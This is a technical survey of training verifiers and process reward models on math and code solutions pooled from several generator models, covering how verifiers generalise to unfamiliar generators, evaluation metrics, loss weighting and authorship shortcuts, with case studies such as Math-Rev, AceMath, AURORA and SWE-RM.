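# Multi-generator training mixtures and ensembles for robust verification

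## What verifiers do and how they are tested on unfamiliar models

A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution written by another model, the generator, is correct. Language models solve many mathematics and programming problems on some attempts but not others, so a developer can sample several solutions and keep the one the verifier scores highest. The developer can also use the verifier's score as the reward when training the generator further. Most verifiers learn from the solutions of one or a few generators, and their accuracy often drops when developers apply them to solutions from others. It is hard to measure how much of the drop comes from the verifier's training and how much from the new solutions being harder to judge.

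### One problem, two solutions

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses a grade-school problem about how much a man named Tim saves each month by replacing a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper as a bundle. A correct solution prices the bundle at 20 × 0.8 = $16, adds Netflix to get $26, and subtracts that from $60 to get $34. The flawed solution in the paper treats $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, despite the word "each", and so prices the bundle at 10 × 0.8 = $8. The arithmetic after that mistake is correct, but it gives a total of $18 and a wrong answer of $42.

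An outcome verifier takes the problem and the whole solution and outputs a single estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The outcome verifier in the paper gave the flawed solution 0.999. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so a good one would mark down the $8 step in particular. A rule, such as taking the lowest score, then combines the step scores into one score for the solution. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and its score is the probability it assigns to the word "Yes". The paper's generative verifier calculated that the bundle should cost $16, and its score, averaged over several sampled chains of reasoning, was 0.0015. This hand-picked example illustrates the difference between the designs but is little evidence of which is better in general.

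Best-of-N means sampling N solutions and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. With Tim's two solutions as the candidates, the outcome verifier above picks the correct one only if it scores it higher than 0.999. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set the pattern for much later work. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong, and trained a separate verifier on the labels. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as N grew to about 400 and then started to fall. They attributed the fall to larger samples containing more wrong solutions that the verifier scores too highly. Best-of-N is therefore a harsh test of a verifier, because one wrong solution with a high enough score is selected over every correct one.

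### Where the labels come from

The marks in that experiment came from checking the final answer, which is cheap but lets through solutions that reach the right number by bad reasoning. This matters more as problems get harder. When Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts go through solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and in 51.8% of those for the Olympiad-level Omni-MATH set. Comparing the answers can also go wrong when they are more complicated than a number. On 168 such comparisons, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a rule-based checker agreed with the true label 5.95% of the time, against 95.24% for a prompted language model, GPT-OSS-120B. (A score that far below a coin flip suggests a set full of cases the rules cannot handle.)

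Code is usually labeled by whether it passes a set of tests. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) label patches this way in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* and point out that the label measures agreement with the benchmark's tests, which is weaker than correctness.

Step labels take more work. People can read each step and mark it, as they did for PRM800K, a public dataset of step labels on solutions by GPT-4. A cheaper method uses rollouts: from a given step, a model writes several continuations, and the step's label is the share that reach the right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, sampled 15 solutions per problem and 16 continuations per step. Suppose 4 of the 16 succeed. The plain "soft" label is 4/16 = 0.25, while the "hard" label is 1, because at least one continuation got there. Their own label sits in between:

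label = (1/η) × ln(average of e^(η·r)), where r is 1 for a continuation that succeeds and 0 for one that fails.

With η = 2, one of the settings they used, the same step gets a label of about 0.48. A small η keeps the label close to the soft version, and a large η moves it towards the hard one.

A strong model can also label solution steps. In *ScalePRM* (2025), Qwen3-32B judges every step of solutions by the smaller Qwen2.5-14B without a reference answer, so the accuracy of the labels is limited by Qwen3-32B's own mathematical ability.

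Rollout labels record how likely one particular model is to solve the problem from a given step. Zheng and colleagues argue that these labels depend heavily on the model that wrote the continuations, and so are a poor guide to steps that other models write.

### Why a change of generator hurts

Solutions from different models differ in ways that have nothing to do with correctness. When Zheng and colleagues gathered solutions from twelve generators, some models used many blank lines and wrote short, incomplete steps, while others put several deductions into one long paragraph. A PRM trained on short fragments has had little practice with long paragraphs. Models may also choose different methods, with one setting up an equation where another works through cases. The developers of RetrievalPRM, a PRM that consults similar solved problems, call this mismatch "step OOD", for out-of-distribution.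 The mistakes differ too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that weak generators make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, whereas strong ones tend to carry an early mistake coherently through to the end. A verifier can therefore score well on a single generator by learning cues specific to that generator. Cobbe and colleagues found that small verifiers did well on the output of much larger generators, and suspected that the verifiers were relying on such "relatively coarse heuristics".

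*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reported an early sign of trouble with verifiers on unfamiliar models. It trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, and used it on samples from Google's PaLM 2 models. Even plain best-of-N exploited the PRM. The paper attributed this to the difference between the two models' solutions, but it switched to automatic labels for PaLM 2's own solutions and never tested that explanation.

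Zhang, Wang and colleagues (December 2024) trained verifiers on solutions by Mistral-MetaMath-7B, then used them to pick among solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The PRM is the one trained on their entropy-regularized labels.

| Generator | Problems | One sample | PRM, best of 64 | Outcome verifier, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
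| Mistral-MetaMath-7B (seen) | GSM8K | 78.1 | 89.5 | 88.1 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B (seen) | MATH500 | 29.4 | 41.3 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL (held-out) | GSM8K | 88.2 | 90.7 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL (held-out) | MATH500 | 51.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 |

On GSM8K, the grade-school set, the PRM's gain over a single sample falls from 11.4 points to 2.5, and the outcome verifier's falls from 10 points to zero. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the PRM's gain halves and the outcome verifier's falls from 9.9 points to 2.4. The outcome verifier also did worse on MATH500 with 64 DeepSeek samples than with 16 (53.4% against 55.2%), a difference of only nine problems.

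The paper attributes this to the rollouts. When the weaker Mistral model could not finish a solution from a step, the step got a low label, so the verifier learned to score it low even though a stronger model could have succeeded from there. That seems plausible for the PRM, but it cannot explain the result for the outcome verifier, which learned only from final answers and did worse.

One explanation for part of the decline is that a generator that already solves 88% of the problems leaves less room for improvement. As a share of the problems that a single sample fails, the PRM recovered 52% with the seen generator and 21% with the held-out one on GSM8K, and 17% and 12% on MATH500. The decline therefore remains after this correction, but it is fairly modest on MATH500, the harder set. The experiment did not include a verifier trained on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's own solutions and tested on the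 same samples, so we can't tell how much better such a verifier would have done.

### The generator gap and retention

Best-of-N results mix the verifier's skill with the generator's. A more direct measure uses labelled solutions and counts correct verdicts. A held-out generator is one whose solutions played no part in the verifier's training, and the generator gap is then:

generator gap = accuracy on seen generators − accuracy on held-out generators,

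with problems of the same kind and difficulty on both sides. Accuracy here had better be balanced accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues define as the average of two rates: how often the verifier accepts correct solutions and how often it rejects wrong ones. Otherwise a verifier that accepts everything scores 80% on a generator that is right 80% of the time. With balanced accuracy, guessing scores 50%.

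The gap alone flatters weak verifiers, which have little to lose. Chance-corrected retention gives the share of the verifier's skill that survives the change of generator:

retention = (held-out accuracy − chance) / (seen accuracy − chance).

The gap and retention can rank verifiers differently, as two invented examples show. The first verifier scores 82% on seen generators and 74% on held-out ones, so its gap is 8 points and its retention is 24/32 = 75%. The second scores 62% and 56%. Its gap is smaller, at 6 points, but its retention is only 6/12 = 50%, meaning it loses half of its above-chance accuracy on held-out generators. It makes sense to report both measures, because retention is unreliable when seen accuracy is close to chance. The denominator is then so small that a point or two of noise can change the result greatly.

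It is hard to match the difficulty of verifying different generators' solutions, and using the same problems for every generator is not enough. Zhou and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to verify solutions, without training them as verifiers. On problems where every generator had made at least one error, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Because Qwen2.5-72B had no verifier training, this drop cannot be a generator gap, though it would look just like one.

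Recent coding results from Mohsin and colleagues show the same issue. Their verifier is a coding agent that writes a test for a proposed patch and uses the outcome as its verdict. They trained it against wrong patches made largely by mutating existing ones, then evaluated it on software issues outside the training set. It rejected 91% of wrong patches made with familiar mutations, 79% of those from a generator excluded from training, and 74% of wrong repairs written by independent systems. Its acceptance of correct patches fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%. Balanced accuracy was 85.5% with familiar mutations and 76% with independent systems, a gap of 9.5 points and a retention of 73%.

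They attribute the decline to distribution shift rather than difficulty because the issues stayed fixed. But the base model, before any of this training, declined by more than the trained verifier did, from 72% to 51%. This suggests that real wrong repairs are harder for any verifier to catch than artificial ones, and that the training carried over rather well. The breakdown omits how often the base model accepted correct patches, so some of its decline could be due to a change in strictness. Even so, an untrained baseline takes little effort to run, and a performance gap is hard to interpret without one.

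### Kinds of unfamiliarity

A "held-out" generator can differ from the training generator in size, family or reasoning style. For a verifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's solutions, the mildest test is a different size, such as Qwen2.5-72B, which shares much of the smaller model's training and presumably many of its tendencies. Holding out a family means testing on Llama or Gemma models, which other companies trained on other data. Holding out a reasoning style might mean testing on long exploratory text with false starts and retractions when the verifier has only seen tidy textbook derivations. A PRM that scores a whole solution by its worst step will wrongly reject some of these solutions, since the generator may retract the bad step two lines later.

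Experiments rarely change just one of these. The Mistral-to-DeepSeek test above kept the size at 7 billion parameters but changed the family, the training method and the strength. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that a generative PRM does well in best-of-N when the generator is Gemma-3-12b-it instead of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a switch that changes both family and size. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests verifiers of translations into formal logic on unfamiliar formal styles. It uses AUROC, the probability that a verifier ranks a random correct item above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing). An outcome verifier's score fell from 0.762 on familiar material to 0.528 on the ProverQA dataset, while the paper's generative verifier stayed at about 0.96. But the datasets change along with the styles, and the same generative verifier scored only 0.642 on another dataset.

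The generator can also change during training. When a verifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model being trained is in effect a new generator after enough updates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, notes that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs and so may understate the errors verifiers make during training.

### ProcessBench and its average

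The standard public test for step-level verifiers is ProcessBench, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) is among the recent papers that still use it. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models to problems from four datasets, ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as fully correct. Three annotators had to agree, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three of five did. The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. A step such as 10 + 8 = $18 may be correct arithmetic but rely on an earlier mistake.

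The score is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and accuracy on correct ones (b), or 2ab/(a + b). A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions but locates the error in only 30% of flawed ones gets 45, below the simple average of 60. A verifier that never flags anything gets 0.

A high average F1 over the four subsets does not show that a verifier copes with unfamiliar generators, because the average does not separate the generators it trained on from the rest of the twelve. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, whose solutions come from GPT-4, so all twelve generators are held-out for it and there is no score on seen generators to compare with its average of 56.5. For a verifier trained on Qwen solutions, the average would mix seen and held-out generators in unknown proportions.

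The mix of generators also shifts with problem difficulty. Four of the twelve generators, including both 1.5-billion-parameter models, contribute nothing to the two hardest subsets. In the GSM8K subset, Qwen2-1.5B supplies 37 flawed solutions and 4 correct ones, while Qwen2.5-72B supplies 2 flawed and 21 correct, so the score for catching errors depends largely on weak models' mistakes. Before annotation, Qwen2.5-72B re-divided every solution into steps of comparable size. This made sense for annotation, but it removes one of the main differences that cause a PRM to make mistakes on a new generator.

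Each ProcessBench case records which model wrote it, so anyone who knows a verifier's training data can compute separate scores for seen and held-out models. However, splitting the cases this way can leave small samples. Llama-3.1-70B has only 19 correct solutions in the Omni-MATH subset, so one changed verdict moves the accuracy on them by about five percentage points.

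## Training on solutions from many models

If a verifier does badly on unfamiliar generators because it has learned the habits of one, the obvious remedy is to train it on solutions from several. This requires no new type of verifier or label. But some generators are right far more often than others, so the verifier can learn to recognise which generator produced a solution instead of checking it.

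### Why a mixture should help

Suppose generator A's short solutions are correct 80% of the time and its long ones only 30%, because it tends to ramble when it can't solve a problem. If it writes equal numbers of each, a verifier trained only on A gets 75% of its verdicts right by accepting the short solutions and rejecting the long ones. Generator B has the opposite pattern, with 30% of its short solutions correct and 80% of its long ones. In an equal pool of the two, 55% of solutions are correct at either length. Length no longer predicts correctness, so the verifier needs some other feature to lower its loss. The best candidate is whether the steps are valid, because an invalid step is an error regardless of which generator produced it.

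This argument may fail if the verifier can tell A's writing from B's, because it can then keep both habits, preferring short solutions from A and long ones from B. Adding generators makes this harder, since the verifier has more rules to memorise and fewer examples of each, but doesn't rule it out.

The worry about superficial cues is well founded for reward models, which are closely related to verifiers and learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *DynaCF* that reward models often exploit shortcuts instead of learning what makes a response good. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists verbosity, sycophancy and tone among the cues. Both papers are about human preferences, and "good" is a vaguer standard than "correct", so the problem may be milder for mathematics.

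Pooling also gives the verifier a wider range of mistakes to learn from. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains verifiers of written proofs on step labels that come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Its wrong proofs are all Claude's own mistakes, and the paper warns that they may cover a narrower range of errors than a proof verifier should detect. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used four generators for this reason, and found that the choice of generator changes a proof's length and tone, the theorems it relies on and the errors it tends to contain.

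### Weighting the generators

With G generators in the pool, the verifier's training loss is a weighted sum:

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + w_G L_G(θ), with the weights adding up to 1.

Here θ stands for the verifier's parameters, and L₁(θ) is its average loss on the first generator's solutions. Pooling all the solutions into one dataset implicitly weights each generator by its share of the examples. A generator that supplies 90,000 of 100,000 solutions gets a weight of 0.9, so the other generators' solutions may have little effect on the verifier.

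Equal weighting sets every weight to 1/G, so that each generator counts the same however many solutions it supplied. The alternative is to minimise the largest of the losses, which is called group distributionally robust optimisation. The two methods can lead to different choices of verifier. In an invented example with three generators, one verifier has losses of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.65, and another has 0.38, 0.38 and 0.44. The first is better under equal weighting because its average loss is 0.35 against 0.40, but the second has the lower worst loss, at 0.44 against 0.65.

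A developer can approximate the worst-case version by multiplying each weight by e^(η × loss) after every batch and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. For the first verifier, with η = 1, one update moves the weights from a third each to about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Training then concentrates on the third generator until its loss falls.

The verifier's loss on one generator's solutions can stay high because a third of their labels are wrong, or because the errors are too subtle for a verifier of this size. Those solutions then take training weight that would be more useful on other generators. Strong generators are the most likely to cause this, since their mistakes are harder to spot. Equal weighting seems the safer default, but focusing on the worst generator makes sense for a developer who trusts the labels and expects the next generator to resemble the hardest one in the pool.

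### Learning the author instead of the reasoning

Neither weighting scheme prevents the most serious failure of pooling, in which the verifier learns to recognize which model produced a solution instead of checking whether the solution is correct. Suppose generator A is right 90% of the time, generator B is right 30% of the time, and the pool contains 100 solutions from each. A verifier that accepts everything by A and rejects everything by B correctly judges about 90 of A's solutions and 70 of B's, so it is about 80% accurate without checking any reasoning. If a developer then applies it to a new model that writes like A but is right only 40% of the time, the verifier accepts everything and its accuracy falls to 40%.

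Balanced accuracy reveals when a verifier accepts everything, but it does not reveal this verifier's failure if the developer computes it over the whole pool. The verifier accepts 90 of the 120 correct solutions (75%) and rejects 70 of the 80 wrong ones (87.5%), so its balanced accuracy is a respectable 81%. Computing balanced accuracy separately for each generator is more informative, because it gives 50% on both A and B, which is no better than guessing.

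For the shortcut to work, a model must be able to recognise a generator from its text. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model to do this. One language model continues a passage twice and a second model continues it once, and the reward model learns to score the first model's second continuation above the other model's. The developers used 3.6 trillion tokens from 131 base models and 53 chat models to prepare the reward model for ordinary reward modelling. Training at that scale would make little sense if generators left no recognisable trace. A carelessly assembled pool of solutions unintentionally trains a verifier to recognise generators too, with the added incentive that authorship predicts the label.

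### Balancing the pool

The developer can keep authorship from predicting correctness by balancing correct and wrong solutions within each model's output. From A's solutions, the developer keeps the 10 wrong ones and 10 of the 90 correct ones, and from B's, the 30 correct ones and 30 of the 70 wrong ones. The rule "A is right, B is wrong" is then accurate 50% of the time. If the developer balances only the pool as a whole, by dropping 40 correct solutions at random to leave 80 of each label, the rule is still about 81% accurate, because most of the correct solutions are still A's and most of the wrong ones are still B's.

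Balancing within each generator discards 120 of the 200 labels in this case. The developer can keep all of them by reweighting instead, so that each of A's wrong solutions counts nine times as much as each of its correct ones. But ten solutions then carry half of A's total weight, so a single labeling error among them does a lot of damage.

Problems need the same treatment as generators. If every solution to a hard problem is wrong, the verifier can learn to reject anything that looks like an attempt at a hard problem. *AgentV-RL* (2026), which trains a verifier that can use tools, samples eight solutions to each question and drops questions where all eight are right or all eight are wrong. It keeps questions with seven right solutions and one wrong, so the question still partly predicts whether a solution is right.

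Many verifiers learn to score a correct solution above a wrong solution to the same problem. Because both solutions share the problem, the verifier can't use it to tell them apart, but it can still use which generator wrote each one. If A and B have the success rates above on every problem, then in a random pair of one correct and one wrong solution, A wrote the correct one and B the wrong one 66% of the time. The reverse happens 3% of the time, and one generator wrote both in the other 31%. A verifier that always scores A's solutions above B's, and guesses when one generator wrote both, ranks 81% of pairs correctly.

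Pairing solutions to the same problem from the same generator prevents this. The usual pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so any bonus the verifier gives for sounding like generator A appears in both scores and cancels out. Increasing the bonus therefore does not reduce the loss.

Pairing solutions from the same generator has two drawbacks. First, a problem yields a pair only if the generator produces both a correct and a wrong solution to it. With four samples per problem, B does so on 75% of problems but A on only 34%, assuming that all problems are equally hard for a given generator. Real figures will be lower, since a model tends to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Second, the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, which can differ between generators. This matters a good deal if the developer wants to accept every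 solution that scores above 0.8, but not for best-of-N, where one generator writes all the candidates and only their order counts.

### Math-Rev and Code-Rev

In *Improving LLM Reasoning Through Scaling Inference Computation with Collaborative Verification*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built Math-Rev for mathematics and Code-Rev for programs, two early verifiers trained on solutions pooled from several models. Math-Rev's training solutions came from two general models, Mistral and Phi3, and two mathematics models, InternLM2-Math and MAmmoTH2-plus. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, presumably from each of the four models. After removing duplicates, they had 159,778 correct and 100,794 incorrect solutions, or about 17 per problem. They then used SimPO to train the verifier on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. SimPO raises the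 probability that the verifier would generate the correct solution and lowers it for the incorrect one, and that probability serves as the score.

They report "no significant difference" between the gains on generators that supplied training data and on generators that did not. That finding came from a first round of verifiers built on Mistral-7B. The table gives MATH500 results for the final Math-Rev, which is built on a MAmmoTH model and chooses among 64 samples. "Single answer" means the solution the generator produces by choosing the most likely word at each step, and "majority vote" means the most common final answer, chosen without a verifier. Both baselines are back-calculated from the percentage gains in the paper.

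| Generator | In training pool? | Single answer | Majority vote | Math-Rev's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | yes | 12.8 | 21.0 | 32.6 |
| InternLM2-Math-7B | yes | 35.8 | 55.8 | 62.0 |
| Phi3-14B | yes | 23.6 | 46.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | no | 30.0 | 36.8 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-7B-it | no | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | no | 52.0 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

Measured against a single answer, Math-Rev seems to help familiar generators more. The three familiar generators gain 20 to 27 points, and the unfamiliar ones gain 5 to 17. But InternLM2-Math and Phi3 gain 20 points or more from majority voting alone, which doesn't use the verifier. Measured against the majority vote, Math-Rev adds 5 to 12 points on the familiar generators and 8 to 9 on the two small unfamiliar ones, which supports the claim that familiarity makes no difference. On Llama-3-70B, however, Math-Rev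 does worse than the majority vote. That model is both unfamiliar and much larger than any in the pool, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two factors.

The experiment also doesn't show whether pooling helped, because Liang and colleagues did not train a verifier on any one of the four sources alone. A verifier trained on the same number of Mistral solutions might have transferred to Gemma equally well. They compared Math-Rev with Math-Shepherd, an earlier PRM, on samples from a Mistral model tuned for mathematics. Math-Rev reached 46.6% on MATH500 with 64 samples, while Math-Shepherd reached 37.3% with 256. They credit the higher accuracy to both SimPO and the mixture of sources, but the comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pooling.

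The training pairs match solutions by problem but not by generator, so the verifier could have learned to score solutions by which model wrote them. The results cannot show whether this happened, because a single generator wrote all the candidates in each test. A verifier that gave higher scores to Phi3's style would raise all of Phi3's solutions equally, leaving their ranking unchanged.

Code-Rev was trained on 132,089 correct and 145,345 incorrect programs from Llama-3-8B, Phi3, CodeGemma and CodeQwen1.5. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeekCoder, the only generator in the test that it had not trained on, from 75.2% to 77.5%. That gain of 2.3 points is within the range of 0.5 to 3.1 points for the four generators it had trained on. The gains depended on giving the verifier a language model's written explanation of each program along with the code.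 When the verifier was given only the code, its picks were less accurate than a single answer for four of the five generators, including three it had trained on, so a large training set from four models was not enough by itself.

### AceMath

*AceMath* (2024) built a larger pool to train an outcome verifier, which it calls a reward model. For each of about 350,000 problems, it sampled four solutions from each of 14 models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek models. It labelled the solutions using GPT-4o-mini's answers as the reference. It also added short solutions for 2,000 multiple-choice problems, so that the verifier would not penalise brevity, and solutions from the AceMath models for another 30,000 problems.

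Each problem contributes six solutions, with roughly as many correct as wrong, and the loss compares every correct one with every wrong one:

loss = average over all such pairs of −ln σ(score of correct − score of wrong),

where σ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Three correct and three wrong solutions make nine pairs. Replacing this loss with separate right-or-wrong judgments lowered the 72-billion-parameter verifier's average from 69.5 to 68.7 on the developers' own benchmark. The direction is what one would expect if comparison within a problem removes the difficulty cue, though the effect is small.

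The pool balances correct and wrong solutions within each problem but not within each generator. The way the six solutions were selected may even strengthen the link between a solution's generator and its label. To exclude correct solutions that the answer-checker had marked wrong, the developers ranked candidates with an existing verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. They then drew correct examples from its 14 highest-scored candidates and wrong examples from its 14 lowest-scored. If that verifier gives higher scores to the style of certain generators, those generators will supply a disproportionate share of the correct examples. This step improved the 7-billion-parameter version by about a third of a point over random selection.

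AceMath-RewardBench covers seven problem sets. Each problem has 64 solutions, eight from each of eight models, and the verifier picks one of eight drawn at random. The 72-billion-parameter AceMath verifier averaged 69.5%, compared with 68.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and 65.0% for majority voting. The benchmark does not test the AceMath verifier on unfamiliar generators, because four of the eight models (two Llama models, DeepSeek-Math and Mathstral) were in its training pool, and the other four are mathematics models from the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, which the pool also covers.

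Mixing candidates from different generators also makes authorship a useful cue at test time. The strongest of the eight generators, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, averages 68% on nearly the same problem sets when it gives a single answer. A random draw of eight solutions includes at least one of its own about 68% of the time. A verifier that always chose a solution by the strongest generator present would therefore score about 65%, level with majority voting and only two or three points below AceMath's 7-billion-parameter verifier at 67.4%. There is no sign that the AceMath verifiers do this, though the benchmark would reward it.

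Another test avoids the problem by using only samples from AceMath-7B-Instruct. Accuracy with the larger verifier rose from 72.6% with 8 samples to 74.4% with 128, so the verifier can tell good solutions from bad ones by the same model. However, AceMath-7B-Instruct was one of the generators used in training. The ablations cover the base model, the selection of solutions and the loss, but all use 14 generators.

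AceMath's developers also take their results on RewardMATH as evidence that varied training solutions help. In this test, a verifier must find one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, among nine wrong ones by various models. Several verifiers that score above 94% on an older test with human-written correct solutions score only 17% to 37% here. AceMath's larger verifier scores 68.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scores 68.5%. AceMath's smaller verifier, trained on the same mixture as the larger one, scores 57.8%. On these numbers, size accounts for a good part of the advantage.

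### AURORA and UniversalBench

A mixed pool poses an extra difficulty for a PRM because generators divide their solutions into steps differently. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to split every solution wherever the argument reaches an intermediate conclusion, regardless of line breaks. The model returns the steps as structured data, which makes it easy to check that it hasn't altered the text. The same model then labels each step with the help of the reference answer, and *AURORA* averages the results from three different prompts.

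AURORA trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 690,000 examples, using solutions sampled from five models with two prompt templates. The PRM averaged 74.3 on ProcessBench, hardly more than the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose training solutions came from Qwen models. So AURORA introduced a second test, UniversalBench, with 1,849 solutions by seven models to 662 problems. It includes long exploratory solutions in which the generator goes back and corrects itself, and human annotators judged every step instead of stopping at the first error. On UniversalBench, AURORA's PRM scored 74.5 and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 65.6.

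The lead is 5 to 18 points on the four subsets of long solutions and 3 to 7 points on the three subsets of ordinary ones. This fits the idea that exposure to varied writing helps most where the writing is least familiar. However, the best rival was a PRM trained on PRM800K, which contains human-labeled solutions from only one generator, GPT-4. This PRM scored 68.5, closer to the AURORA verifier than the Qwen-trained verifier came, and beat the AURORA verifier 65.4 to 62.8 on the long solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

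It is doubtful whether UniversalBench tests any held-out generators. Tan and colleagues never name the five training models. Their appendices list the seven test models, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, two Llama 3.1 models and the long-reasoning model QwQ, and the paper uses the same symbol for the set of training models and the set of test models. The simplest reading is that the five are a subset of the seven, in which case UniversalBench mostly measures performance on familiar generators. Even if the two sets don't overlap, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct split and labelled the training solutions and also wrote some of the test solutions.

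The verifiers also differ in several other ways. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained to find the first error, while the AURORA verifier was trained to judge the steps after it too, which UniversalBench scores. Half of the AURORA verifier's training examples included the reference answer. The nine-point gain reflects all of these differences, so it is weak evidence of how much the five generators contributed.

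### Proofs and coding agents

Verifiers of written proofs need more varied training data than verifiers of final answers, because a proof can fail in many ways. Yang and colleagues built a pool of solutions by DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, using several sources of problems and several ways of prompting for a proof. They call each combination of source, prompt and generator a slice.

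To label the proofs, they collected five verdicts on each from three language models and kept only the proofs with unanimous verdicts. People then checked a sample from each of 30 slices, and they discarded the 12 slices where the models agreed with the human checkers too rarely. The final set has 20,904 labelled proofs and took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for full manual checking. Auditing by slice is a sensible way to spend an annotation budget on a pool, since labelling errors tend to be similar across a slice. It also narrows the pool, presumably by removing the hardest proofs, because the models couldn't judge proofs in the rejected slices reliably.

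Prompts can create a shortcut similar to the authorship one. When Yang and colleagues asked a model to rephrase a reference proof, the result was usually correct, whereas proofs written from scratch often contained invented lemmas or missed cases. A verifier could therefore learn to accept anything that reads like a reworded textbook. Yang and colleagues also hid key steps of a reference proof and asked a model to fill them in, which counters this shortcut by producing wrong proofs in a textbook style.

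The largest of their verifiers, with 32 billion parameters, correctly judged 82.4% of the proofs in their own test, up from 72.5% before training. The test has 238 proofs from 51 questions, so the gain is about 24 proofs. On two collections that other teams assembled, the 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 75.7% and from 59.3% to 67.5%. The gains on other teams' collections are more persuasive, though they reflect the whole training recipe, including changes to the reinforcement learning, and not just the choice of generators.

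For coding agents, the verifier evaluates a trajectory, the full record of an agent's actions while trying to fix a software issue. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on pooled trajectories from Qwen3-Coder and Claude-4 models, which they labelled by running tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, using the verifier to choose the best of 32 attempts raised the share of issues resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. Both models belong to the Qwen3-Coder family, which also supplied training trajectories.

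In their experiments on the amount of data, verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes became less accurate when choosing among more attempts. They attribute this to unfamiliar trajectories, which are more common in larger samples and can lead the verifier to choose wrongly. Accuracy improved as the training set grew to about 25,000 trajectories, but little beyond that. A developer who splits a few thousand labels among many generators may therefore have too few overall, however varied they are.

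They also varied the ratio of successful to failed trajectories while keeping the total fixed. Two successes to one failure worked better than an even split on all their measures, for both generators. With Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the average mismatch between the verifier's stated confidence and its actual success rate was 0.08 at two to one, 0.13 at one to one and 0.35 at one to eight. A balanced pool can still use the two-to-one ratio, because authorship is useless for predicting success whenever every generator has the same ratio.

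Shum and colleagues also give a reason not to judge a pooled verifier by best-of-N alone. Two of their early verifiers improved best-of-N by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one was much better at separating good trajectories from bad ones across the whole set. When used as a reward for reinforcement learning, that verifier produced steady improvement, while training with the other collapsed. Best-of-N only measures whether the top-ranked attempt is right, so a verifier can do well on it even if its scores are poorly matched to success rates.

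Some developers have good reason to train a verifier on solutions from a single model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the verifier's first training proofs all came from a variant of one DeepSeek model, and human experts scored a sample of them. A verifier used mainly to improve that same model's proofs has less need to judge proofs from other models.

The kind of verifier matters too. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) uses only GPT-4.1 outputs to learn small Python programs that check a model's output. These programs often worked on other models' outputs, raising F1 by up to 54.4 points, although a few settings showed no gain or a slight loss, as with GPT-5.4 on a set of function-calling tasks. A program that tests whether an output meets a requirement depends little on tone or length, so it can pick up fewer of one generator's habits.

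## Training on altered solutions

A developer can also get more varied training data by altering the solutions they already have. If these are all tidy textbook derivations, another model can rewrite them more loosely, merge steps or change the notation. This imitates some of the variety of many generators without sampling from them. It also reduces the labeling needed, because a paraphrase of a correct solution should still be correct, and a correct solution with an inserted error should be wrong.

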